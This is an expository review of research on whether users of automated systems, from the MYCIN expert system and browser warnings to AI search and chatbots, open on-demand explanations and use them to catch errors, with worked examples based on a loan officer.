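# Explanations on request: do users of automated systems seek and use them well?

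## What does it mean to leave the explanation to the user?

An *explanation on request* is an account of an automated output that appears only if the user asks for it. Many automated systems offer explanations this way. For example, a loan officer at a bank might open an application and see the rating "high risk" beside a button labeled "Why?". If she presses the button, the system displays some account of how it arrived at the rating. If she doesn't, she decides using the rating, the file and what she knows about lending. Other forms of explanation on request include a dashboard behind a tab, a chat box and a legal right to demand reasons.

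The arrangement spares busy people a lot of reading, but it depends on the officer pressing the button when it matters, above all when the rating is wrong.

### What the button can open

*XABPs* (2025), a paper on explaining automated business processes, lists feature importance, representative examples and counterfactuals among the ways to build an explanation. *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a classification of explanation types, includes accounts that point to earlier cases and accounts of why the system gave this output instead of that one. Chatbots have made written rationales and links to sources common as well. Behind the button the loan officer might therefore find any of these:

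- A feature attribution, which gives the amount by which each input pushed the output up or down: "Existing debt: +14 points of risk. Eight years with one employer: −6 points."
- A counterfactual explanation, which gives a change in the input that would change the output: "For a loan of 18,000 instead of 25,000, the rating would be medium."
- Similar past cases: "Of the 40 earlier applicants most like this one, 11 fell behind on their payments."
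- A written rationale: "Income is steady, but repayments on two other loans already take up much of it."
- Sources: a link to the applicant's credit record and to the paragraph of the bank's lending policy that applies.

The past cases, the feature attribution and the credit record are not interchangeable. Suppose the system treats a debt as open that the applicant paid off last year. The 40 past cases would look in order, because the system matched them to the wrong data. The feature attribution would put the debt at the top of the list whether or not it was still open, so the officer would know what to check but not whether it was correct. Only the credit record would show that the debt was paid. The record is *diagnostic information*, which means its content would differ depending on whether the output (or the user's belief about the system) is right or wrong. An explanation can be clear,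 relevant and honest without containing any diagnostic information.

Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies and found 17 types of explanation content, which they sorted into four groups: the user's own inputs and preferences, the system's inference process, background information, and the features of the alternatives. They also distinguish transparency from *perceived* transparency, since users may think an explanation describes how the system works when it does not. The written rationale seems most exposed to this problem, because a fluent paragraph about steady income and other loans reads well even if the system reached its decision differently.

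For lending, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, conclude from their review of 58 studies that explanations should be fairly detailed and cover personal details, credit history, employment history and how the algorithm works. That is a lot to show under every rating, which is one reason designers put explanations behind a button.

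### Who decides when it appears

The bank can print the reasons under every rating, which is called *preset disclosure*. The designer or the law picks the information in advance, and every user gets it without asking. The bank can instead put the reasons behind the button. Or it can use a *system-timed explanation* and have the system show them at certain moments, for instance when its confidence is low or when the officer is about to approve a loan that it rates as high-risk. Nunes and Jannach make the same division under "display" and call the three options automatic, manual and adaptive.

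The options differ in who has to recognise that the user needs an explanation. Under preset disclosure nobody does, but every officer gets the reasons for every file, including hundreds of routine ones. With a button, the officer has to recognise the need. With system timing, whoever designs the trigger has to anticipate it, and a trigger that depends on low confidence won't show an explanation when the system is wrong but highly confident.

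Real products mix the three. In most of the literature that Haque and colleagues reviewed, a short explanation comes automatically with the output, to avoid overloading the user, and further detail is available on request. AI drawing tools were an exception. Their users need information on demand because they lead the task and do not want a stream of suggestions. So much of what is called explanation on request is a request for *more* explanation. An officer who never presses "Why?" may already have read a one-line reason beside the rating, so a low count of requests means something different there than when the screen shows only the words "high risk".

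### From MYCIN to a theory of use

Users have been able to ask some automated systems "Why?" for about fifty years. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised physicians on infections, chained together if-then rules and prompted the physician with questions as it ran. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by project members, the explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule as LISP code. The group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW.

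*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) includes a session that shows how the commands worked. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (for example, that the organism is rod-shaped and, from a standard staining test, Gram-negative) and displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up one level, to why the category matters, and HOW moves down. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where he had entered it.

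A physician who had made a typing error could have found it through that reply. But he would have had to pick that item from the list and ask about it, and nothing on the screen would have distinguished it from the other items.

MYCIN sometimes printed intermediate conclusions unprompted, but its developers write that they more often thought of explanation as a response to a specific request. They also collected examples of MYCIN's poor responses. A simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier, but the program handled each question without reference to previous ones. Gilbert later concluded that an explanation is better thought of as something the user and system negotiate in dialogue than as a finished item the system hands over.

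In a survey of 200 physicians by the same group, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But people who want a program to have explanations may not open them. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, observed that people had assumed since MYCIN that such systems must provide explanations, and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting users to use them.

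In *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) drew on the experiments available by then, most of them with knowledge-based systems (programs that, like MYCIN, reason from a store of expert knowledge). They propose that explanations matter to users who perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a specific piece of knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. They also propose that users will not open explanations that take too much effort. They therefore recommend that designers provide explanations automatically where these won't get in the way, or else put them behind a hypertext link, and that designers tie explanations to the case at hand instead of offering generic text. They expect explanations to persuade better if they follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim comes with evidence and a justification for moving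 from the evidence to the claim.

Most of this seems sensible, and the point about effort is hard to dispute. But if anomalies are what prompt users to request explanations, a wrong output will prompt a request only if it *looks* wrong. An officer who expects self-employed applicants to be risky will see nothing odd in a mistaken "high risk" rating for one of them, so she has no reason to ask for an explanation when the system's error matches her own belief.

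Gregor and Benbasat count greater trust, agreement and acceptance among the benefits of a well-argued explanation, but these help users only if the system's output is right, and do harm if it is wrong. Nunes and Jannach, who searched the literature in August 2016, found no user study that focused on whether explanations help people tell a system that it is wrong or discover its defects.

### What the user has to get right

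"Self-explanation" can refer to a system explaining itself, which is a goal of much of the field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, describes systems that construct explanations for their own output as a major goal of explainable AI. In research on learning, the word refers to a person explaining something to himself to understand it better. Here it has only this second meaning, as when the officer works out for herself why an application might be risky, whatever the button would have displayed.

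With an explanation on request, the user has four things to get right before a wrong rating turns into a right decision.

The user has to notice that she needs an explanation, which, if Gregor and Benbasat are right, often means noticing that something is wrong. She has to take the time to ask and be willing to hear the answer. She also has to ask the right question. Scott and colleagues list nine basic kinds of question that an explanation facility should handle, including how the system made a decision, how it used a piece of information, and why it did not use one. A loan officer who asks which factors counted most will not learn that the system ignored a guarantor. Finally, the user has to understand the answer, see how it bears on the case, and change her mind if it warrants that. Nunes and Jannach note that non-experts often found the rule traces of early expert systems hard to understand,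 and that in many cases the traces served only for debugging.

Failures add up quickly along such a chain. In an invented example, the system gives 100 wrong ratings. The officer senses a problem in 60 of them and presses the button for 30 of those. In 15 of the 30 she looks at something that would expose the error, and in 10 of the 15 she draws the right conclusion. She has corrected only 10 of the 100 ratings, even though she succeeded at least half the time at every step.

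With preset disclosure, the user doesn't have to notice that she needs an explanation or ask for one, and the designer chooses what to show. She still has to read what is on the screen and use it. If the designer chooses badly and leaves the guarantor out of the standard display, she has no way to ask about the guarantor.

### How studies measure success

Users' opinions of whether an explanation was helpful don't show whether it improved their decisions. Experiments therefore use cases with a known right answer, make the system wrong in some of them, and count how often people follow or reject its recommendations. Following a wrong recommendation is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *wrongful rejection*, which many papers call under-reliance.

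In a hypothetical example, two officers each handle the same 100 applications. The system rates 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. There are only two possible ratings, so an officer who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one.

| | Follows when system is right | Rejects when system is right | Follows when system is wrong | Rejects when system is wrong | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
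| Officer A | 76 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 82 |
| Officer B | 68 | 12 | 6 | 14 | 82 |

Both officers decide correctly 82 times, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would find no difference between them. But A follows 14 of the 20 wrong ratings, an overreliance of 70%, while B follows 6 (30%). B also wrongly rejects 12 of the 80 correct ratings (15%), while A rejects 4 (5%). Which officer is better depends on how accurate the system is and how serious each kind of error is. If the system were right 95 times in 100 and both officers followed and rejected ratings at the same rates, A would get about 92 decisions right and B about 84. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of everything will lower overreliance, so a drop in overreliance alone does not show that the explanation helped. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines appropriate reliance as telling correct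 advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

The overreliance rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. Many experiments ask people for their own decision first, then show the system's recommendation, then let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only where the user started out right, the advice was wrong and the user switched. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise looks only at cases where the user's first decision differed from the system's. Suppose that, of the 20 cases the system got wrong, officer A was right at first in 10 and switched to the wrong answer in 4 of those. In the other 10, she made the same mistake as the system and kept her answer. Her overreliance is then 4 out of 10, or 40%, where the simple count gave 70%. The strict measure counts only the errors that the advice caused, while the simple one also counts those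 it failed to prevent. Errors of the second kind matter for explanations because an officer who agrees with a wrong rating is the least likely to ask about it.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems, average failure rates were low, but the rates were much higher in some situations. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. But when the two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. When the systems disagreed and one of them was correct, teams switched only 45% of the time, which suggests that the 3.9% figure uses a very broad definition of opportunity.

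Some researchers skip these rates and ask whether the person and system together decide better than the person alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this approach as outcome-oriented. The approach can show whether the tool helps, but it would not distinguish officer A from officer B.

Explanations on request also make overreliance harder to measure. The officers who press "Why?" probably already had doubts or work more carefully in general, so their results make the button look more helpful than it is. A fair measure of overreliance has to include every officer who had the button on the screen, whether or not they pressed it.

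## How often do people ask for an explanation when they can?

People usually don't ask for an explanation when they can. Measured rates run from zero to about 16%, but they aren't directly comparable because some are percentages of diary entries and others of warnings, page visits or whole conversations.

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks about the intelligent systems they used in daily life. The participants wanted an explanation in 7% of their entries. The researchers also interviewed 21 people and found that users could sometimes make sense of a system without an explanation, and that they tended to think viewing one would take more effort than the likely benefit justified.

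The 7% measures how often people wanted an explanation, not how often they opened one. It also comes from the simple systems of 2012, which Bunt and colleagues call "low-cost". If a search engine suggests the wrong ending to a query, the user ignores it and keeps typing. So we can infer little from the figure about a system that rates loan applicants or drafts contracts.

### What users click on

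The largest set of logs comes from browser warnings. A browser shows an SSL warning when it cannot verify a website's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection but often means that the site's owner has set it up badly. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million security warnings of several kinds in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. Chrome's SSL warning had a "Help me understand" button that opened a more detailed explanation, and users clicked it in 1.6% of cases. Firefox put the details of the error behind a "Technical Details" link, which nobody opened, though the sample was much smaller (about 11,000 warnings against Chrome's 16.7 million). Firefox users who wanted to continue to the site had to go through another dialog, where they could view the certificate that had triggered the warning, and 3% of the people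 who saw the dialog did so.

These figures cover only people who had agreed to share usage data, about 1% of users in Firefox's case. Chrome's warning already briefly explained the error, so anyone who clicked "Help me understand" was asking for more explanation.

In AI search, the nearest equivalent to an explanation is a link to a source. The link lets readers check whether an AI-written summary is right, though it doesn't explain how the system produced the summary. Google puts such a summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

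This figure could be an undercount. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and the summaries may have changed by then. They also matched clicks against only the first three sources. However, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, they credited a click to the summary if the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, which could have inflated the figure. Correcting for all this seems unlikely to bring it anywhere near 10%.

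But people often leave a results page without clicking on anything. They clicked on an ordinary result in only 15% of visits to pages without a summary, and in 8% of visits to pages with one. So the 1% partly reflects how people use search engines in general.

The rate was much higher at The Washington Post. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site in October and November 2024. One group saw the usual list of articles, and the other also saw an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. The share of searches that led to a click on a cited source was 14 percentage points higher in the group with AI answers. The other group had no citations to click on, so this suggests that readers opened a cited source after roughly 14% of searches with an AI answer.

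The 14% is probably so much higher than Google's 1% because people who search a newspaper's archive are looking for something to read, and the citations led to articles in that newspaper. Someone who asks Google how long to boil an egg has no such interest in the source. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click for more detail, to verify a claim or to fill a gap in the answer, so many of the 14% may not have been checking anything.

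### What chatbot users do

People may ignore sources even when asked to judge whether an answer is right. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of each answer, without mentioning the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Even so, the students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a 5-point scale. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that the students relied more on whether an answer seemed plausible than on checking its sources.

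This is worse if the 12% is a share of answers than if it is a share of references. In the researchers' own tests, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12% of references, they opened about one per answer, which would be a reasonable spot check. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they left 88% of answers unchecked. Either way, 12 students are too few for a precise estimate.

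Users can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The largest count of this kind comes from *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic used an AI classifier to analyse 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of them, checked facts in 8.7%, and pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%.

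The rates were lower when Claude produced something like code or a document. Users questioned its reasoning in 13% of those conversations, compared with 16.2% of the others, and checked facts in 5.5%, compared with 9.2%. Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as if it needs no questioning. It also points out that users may test the output in ways the conversation doesn't show, for instance by running the code.

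The 15.8% is a share of whole conversations, so it is not directly comparable to the 1.6% for Chrome. Anthropic left out brief exchanges, so every conversation in the sample had several turns. If, hypothetically, conversations averaged ten answers each, and users who questioned Claude did so once, then users questioned about 1.6% of answers. The sample also includes conversations in which Claude's reasoning was fine, so the 15.8% does not measure how often users challenged bad reasoning.

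Many chatbots also offer a *reasoning trace*, an account of the steps the model took before answering. Claude and ChatGPT show a summarised version (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). Measurements of how often users open these traces are hard to find. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), a study of a tool that displays the trace as a diagram the user can edit, some participants liked to monitor the intermediate steps, and one had always wanted to edit them. Others did not think they needed to see the steps. One participant left the reasoning unchanged because it "made a lot of sense". These people were trying out a tool for inspecting reasoning, so we can't infer from their comments how many ordinary users would open a trace.

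*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reports that most explanation interfaces in the research literature are still static. This may be why data is lacking, since researchers can count few requests when their systems give users little to request.

| Source | What users did | Rate | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunt and colleagues | Wanted an explanation | 7% | Diary entries by 14 people |
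| Akhawe and Felt | Clicked "Help me understand" in Chrome | 1.6% | SSL warnings (about 16.7 million) |
| Akhawe and Felt | Opened "Technical Details" in Firefox | 0% | SSL warnings (about 11,000) |
| Akhawe and Felt | Viewed the certificate in Firefox | 3% | Viewers of the "Add Exception" dialog |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicked on a source in a Google AI summary | 1% | Visits to pages with a summary |
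| Lee and colleagues | Clicked on a source in a Washington Post AI answer | About 14% (inferred) | Searches with an AI answer |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicked on a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% | References or answers |
| Anthropic | Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | Conversations with several turns (9,830) |
| Anthropic | Checked facts | 8.7% | The same conversations |

None of these rates comes from a hospital or a bank, where a mistake can do far more harm than a bad search result. Participants in an experiment may also behave quite differently. In Chan's experiment, discussed under "Why do people leave explanations unopened?", 45% of participants opened explanations.

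Most of the rates are also per use, and a rate per user would be higher. Suppose a loan officer has a 2% chance of pressing "Why?" on any given file, independently of the others. Her chance of pressing it at least once in 50 files is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A bank could therefore accurately report either that about 64% of its officers use the explanations or that its officers open them for 2% of files.

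For Chrome, we can put a limit on the difference. The 16.7 million SSL warnings appeared on about 4.5 million installations of the browser, and users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of the warnings, or about 267,000. Even if each of those clicks was on a different installation, users asked for help with an SSL warning on only about 6% of those installations during the study.

### Why people say they want more

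People seem much keener on explanations in surveys and interviews than when they are using a system, as the physicians in the MYCIN survey were. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 19 of 21 people who tried AI search tools found answers that needed more sources. The answers typically drew on about three sources. But when Chapekis and colleagues tracked Google users, they clicked on one of the first three sources in only about 1% of visits.

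These findings can be reconciled, because someone can want a system to offer explanations without wanting to read one every time. For example, a physician might want an explanation only when a recommendation surprises her, which happens with one recommendation in 20. She could reasonably say in a survey that explanations are essential and then open only 5% of them.

Saying yes in a survey is also easy, while opening an explanation takes time and interrupts the task, a drawback that Bunt and colleagues' interviewees had in mind. Surveys tend to ask about a system in general, so people probably think of the cases where an explanation would matter, whereas a log also includes every routine case.

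The setting of a study may inflate answers further. Participants in studies of AI search know that the researchers are interested in its flaws, so they look at sources more critically than they would at home. They may also feel that a responsible person checks sources. But this can't be the full explanation, because Ouyang and Narechania's students knew they were supposed to judge accuracy and still clicked on few references.

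It's also possible that people value sources they never open. Readers who see nine references under an answer may be reassured just because somebody could check it. If so, people are sincere when they ask for more sources, but a system could satisfy them with sources that don't support its answers. Some users would notice, as 13 of the 21 participants in *Search Engines in an AI Era* did when a tool listed sources it had not used in its answer. But they were in a study about the quality of these tools, and a user who opens one source in a hundred visits is less likely to notice.

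None of these studies recorded both what people said they wanted and what the same people then did, so it is hard to know how much each of these reasons contributes.

### What a low rate does not show

It would be a mistake to infer from these numbers that users are careless. Opening an explanation is worth the effort only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If we consider only the benefit of catching errors, that means:

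p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the explanation leads the user to correct a wrong output, L is the loss from an uncorrected error, and c is the time and effort it takes to open and read the explanation.

Suppose 5% of a bank's ratings are wrong, the explanation would lead the officer to correct one wrong rating in five, and each uncorrected error costs the bank $5,000. Opening the explanation is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $50 on average. If reading it takes $3 of her time, she should open it for every file, and opening it for only 2% of files would be a serious failure. A bad film recommendation might cause only an evening's mild disappointment, so a viewer would be right to skip nearly all the explanations.

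The value of q depends on what the explanation contains. If it contains no diagnostic information, q is close to zero and the user loses almost nothing by ignoring it, unless she wants it for another reason, such as learning how lending works. A low request rate might therefore mean that users have learned that the explanations aren't much use. But users generally don't know p. An officer who believes that one rating in 1,000 is wrong, when the true figure is one in 20, will value an explanation at $1 instead of $50 and leave it unopened.

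People who don't open an explanation may still be paying attention. Firefox's "Add Exception" dialog had an option, ticked by default, to remember the user's decision to trust the site. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time, which Akhawe and Felt take as a sign that they were still wary. In Chrome, where the main text of the warning named the error, users proceeded to the site after 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. This gap suggests that at least some users read the main text, although the two errors may also occur on different kinds of sites.

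Still, many Chrome users can't have read much of the SSL warning. Of those who continued to the site, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Continuing that quickly may be a reasonable habit if most SSL warnings a user has seen were false alarms, but it's dangerous when a warning is real.

Users may also check an output without opening the explanation, by comparing it with what they already know, asking a colleague or searching again. At The Washington Post, the share of searches that readers followed with another search, without clicking an article, was 11 percentage points higher with AI answers. Some of those readers may have been checking the answer, while others probably had another question.

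A click also doesn't show that anyone read the explanation. A user may open it by accident, glance at it and close it, and the log will record the same click as it would for someone who studied it for five minutes. The time people spend on explanations that are already on the screen is a better guide, and is discussed under "Do people look for the information that would reveal an error?".

To judge whether people use explanations well, we need to know which ones they open. Suppose two officers each handle 100 ratings, 10 of them wrong, and each opens 10 explanations. One opens the explanations for 8 of the wrong ratings, and the other for only 1. Both open 10% of the explanations, but the second officer does no better than chance. The logs from browsers, search engines and Claude do not show which outputs were wrong. Ouyang and Narechania come closest, since they rated the quality of each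 chatbot's references as well as counting clicks. Their students mostly accepted answers without checking, even for Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy.

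## Do people look for the information that would reveal an error?

People mostly look for information that would reveal an error when a recommendation surprises them. They can therefore catch errors they would not have made themselves, but they miss errors that match what they already believed. Some people who open the right information still fail to take it in.

### What users of expert systems opened

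The earliest evidence comes from the expert systems of the 1990s. In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal (1993) had 80 novices and experts make judgments with the help of a financial analysis system. He compared two types of explanation, which he and Benbasat also distinguished in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*. A *feedforward* explanation is available before the recommendation and describes in general terms how the inputs bear on the question. A *feedback* explanation is available afterwards and explains why the system made that recommendation.

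For a loan officer, a feedforward explanation might be "Lenders treat debt above 40% of income as a warning sign." A feedback explanation might be "The rating is high because this applicant's debts come to 55% of her income." If her debts are actually 25% of her income, only the feedback explanation could reveal the error to the officer.

Dhaliwal's participants opened significantly more feedback explanations than feedforward ones. Those who opened more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments but gave no higher ratings of usefulness. Those who opened more feedforward explanations gave higher ratings but were no more accurate. A designer who relied on users' ratings would therefore have kept the feedforward explanations, even though only the use of feedback explanations was associated with greater accuracy.

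The link between feedback explanations and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants decided how many to open. Careful people may open more explanations and also judge better. (Experiments that separate choosing information from receiving it come under "Do people decide better when they choose what to see or when they are shown it?".)

Dhaliwal also found that people opened more explanations when they agreed moderately with the system than when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all. The low use under strong agreement follows from Gregor and Benbasat's proposal that anomalies prompt requests, but the low use under weak agreement complicates it. A slightly odd recommendation may make the user curious, while she may simply reject a preposterous one. If it really is preposterous, she loses little by skipping the explanation.

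Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, studied why people open explanations by analysing what users said as they thought aloud while working with a financial analysis system. Users asked for explanations when something in the output seemed anomalous to them and made it hard to understand. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in what they used them for.

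An earlier thesis, Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. One version of the system put explanations behind links in the text, and the other gave the same information as ordinary text. People with the links asked for more "deep" explanations, which supply the background knowledge behind the advice, and made more accurate decisions. Because this compares users of two different systems, it is better evidence than Dhaliwal's that opening explanations helps. But even people with the links made only about 37% of their requests for deep explanations while making a judgment. They made the rest at other times, perhaps to learn about finance.

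The professionals also chose a much higher percentage of "How" explanations, which trace the steps to a conclusion, than the students did. The students chose more "Why" explanations, which justify the conclusion, and more "Strategic" ones, which describe the overall approach.

A 2006 experiment with a larger group had a similar result. In it, 64 insolvency professionals at partner or manager level and 82 less senior colleagues used a working expert system on a complex case. The junior group opened more feedforward explanations and definitions, while the senior group opened more feedback explanations and accounts of procedure. The senior group seemed to be looking in the better place, since a mistake about the case is more likely to show up in the steps that led to the recommendation than in a definition. But the more feedback explanations the senior professionals used, the more closely they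 followed the system, which is an improvement only when the system is right.

### Checking a diagnosis against the readings

To test whether people check the right information, researchers need to know which information would expose an error and count how much of it people examine. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this with a simulated spacecraft.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports results for 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the previous few minutes. They had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had two smaller jobs, one of which was to record one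 of the levels every minute.

The researchers identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and measured the share that each student opened. The students had spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers had told them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, the students opened an average of 60% of the necessary readings.

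The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last fault, and 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis. The students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

These percentages describe what the students did while the aid was still right. Those who caught the error had already been checking thoroughly, so they did not have to sense that something was wrong. This counts against relying on surprise to prompt checking, although only about six students caught the error, and they may also have understood the spacecraft better than the others.

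About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. To investigate how this could happen, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) ran a similar experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had shown.

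Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one relevant reading, and the other five had opened them all. Three of those five reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much lower. A fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, accepted it anyway and could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

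Reichenbach and colleagues describe most of these cases as "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students kept clicking as usual but stopped paying attention to what they saw. The students answered after deciding, so some may have read the flow correctly and later misremembered it to fit their decision. Five people are also too few to tell how common the problem is. Still, all five would have appeared in a log of clicks as having checked perfectly.

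### Where physicians look

Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring attention. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse. Each physician examined a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, either safe or deliberately extreme, and the physician could revise the doses.

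The screen also showed four explanations at once, covering the past cases that had influenced the system, the importance of each input, predicted mortality, and the estimated value of different doses. The physicians did not have to ask for any of these, so the study tested whether they chose to look at explanations already on the screen.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to fixations on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, which is a quarter more, but the study had too few physicians to distinguish a difference of this size from chance. The study shows no dramatic increase in attention to explanations when the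 advice was unsafe, but it does not show that physicians ignored them.

The explanations also contained little for physicians to find. For any given patient, they were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so their content could not be diagnostic information in the sense used here. At most, a physician might have noticed that an explanation did not fit the dose beside it. An experiment that put a visible mistake in the explanation of a bad recommendation would be a much better test of whether physicians search well.

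The physicians seem to have caught the errors through their own medical knowledge. Their final doses of the blood-pressure drug were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. For fluid, the two distances were about the same. In a similar simulation, 38 physicians, who may include these 19, rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Many sought help from a senior colleague. They did not go back to the traditional clinical sources to check the advice.

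This fits Dhaliwal's finding that people open few explanations when they disagree strongly. A physician who sees a clearly wrong dose already knows enough to reject it. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme recommendations, and a borderline dose would have been harder to judge.

The physicians' opinions of the explanations would have been a misleading guide to their behavior. They rated the explanations 3.2 for usefulness overall on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they had looked at each.

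### Reading time and surprise

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare formats of explanation and ended up investigating whether people read them. They analysed data from 283 of the participants they recruited online. Each participant looked at the grades, finances and family background of 15 university students and predicted whether each would drop out. After each prediction, the participant saw the AI's suggestion, which was right about 73% of the time, and made a final choice. One group saw the suggestion alone. The other groups also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

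Participants spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They also spent longer on it when they had spent longer on the first choice, perhaps because they were less sure. Compared with no explanation, highlighting made the final choice take 1.9 times as long, the bar chart 3.2 times and the text 4.0 times. Much of the extra time is probably just the time it takes to read a paragraph. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

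In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations that told participants to choose the incorrect answer, against the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

The hidden instruction, however, was in the easiest case of the set. Every participant had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to read further. A few may have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the test did not identify people who weren't taking the task seriously. It does suggest that most people skip the details of an explanation when the system confirms an answer they find obvious, which is harmful only when that answer is wrong.

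Participants' final choices were right in 75.1% of the cases where they took less than two seconds and in 66.8% of those where they took more than 20. They probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this doesn't show that reading lowered their accuracy. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about what they would have achieved by following the AI every time.

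A better measure is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and in 34% of those where it was wrong and they had been right, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. The text and the bar chart both made people more likely to switch. But among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

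### Questions that can't prove the user wrong

A user can look at many cases and still learn nothing about whether she is right if she looks only at cases that would come out the same either way.

In the best-known demonstration, published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fit. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. They proposed 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time, and became confident. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who proposed 1, 2, 3, expecting a "no", would have heard "yes" and learned that the guess was too narrow.

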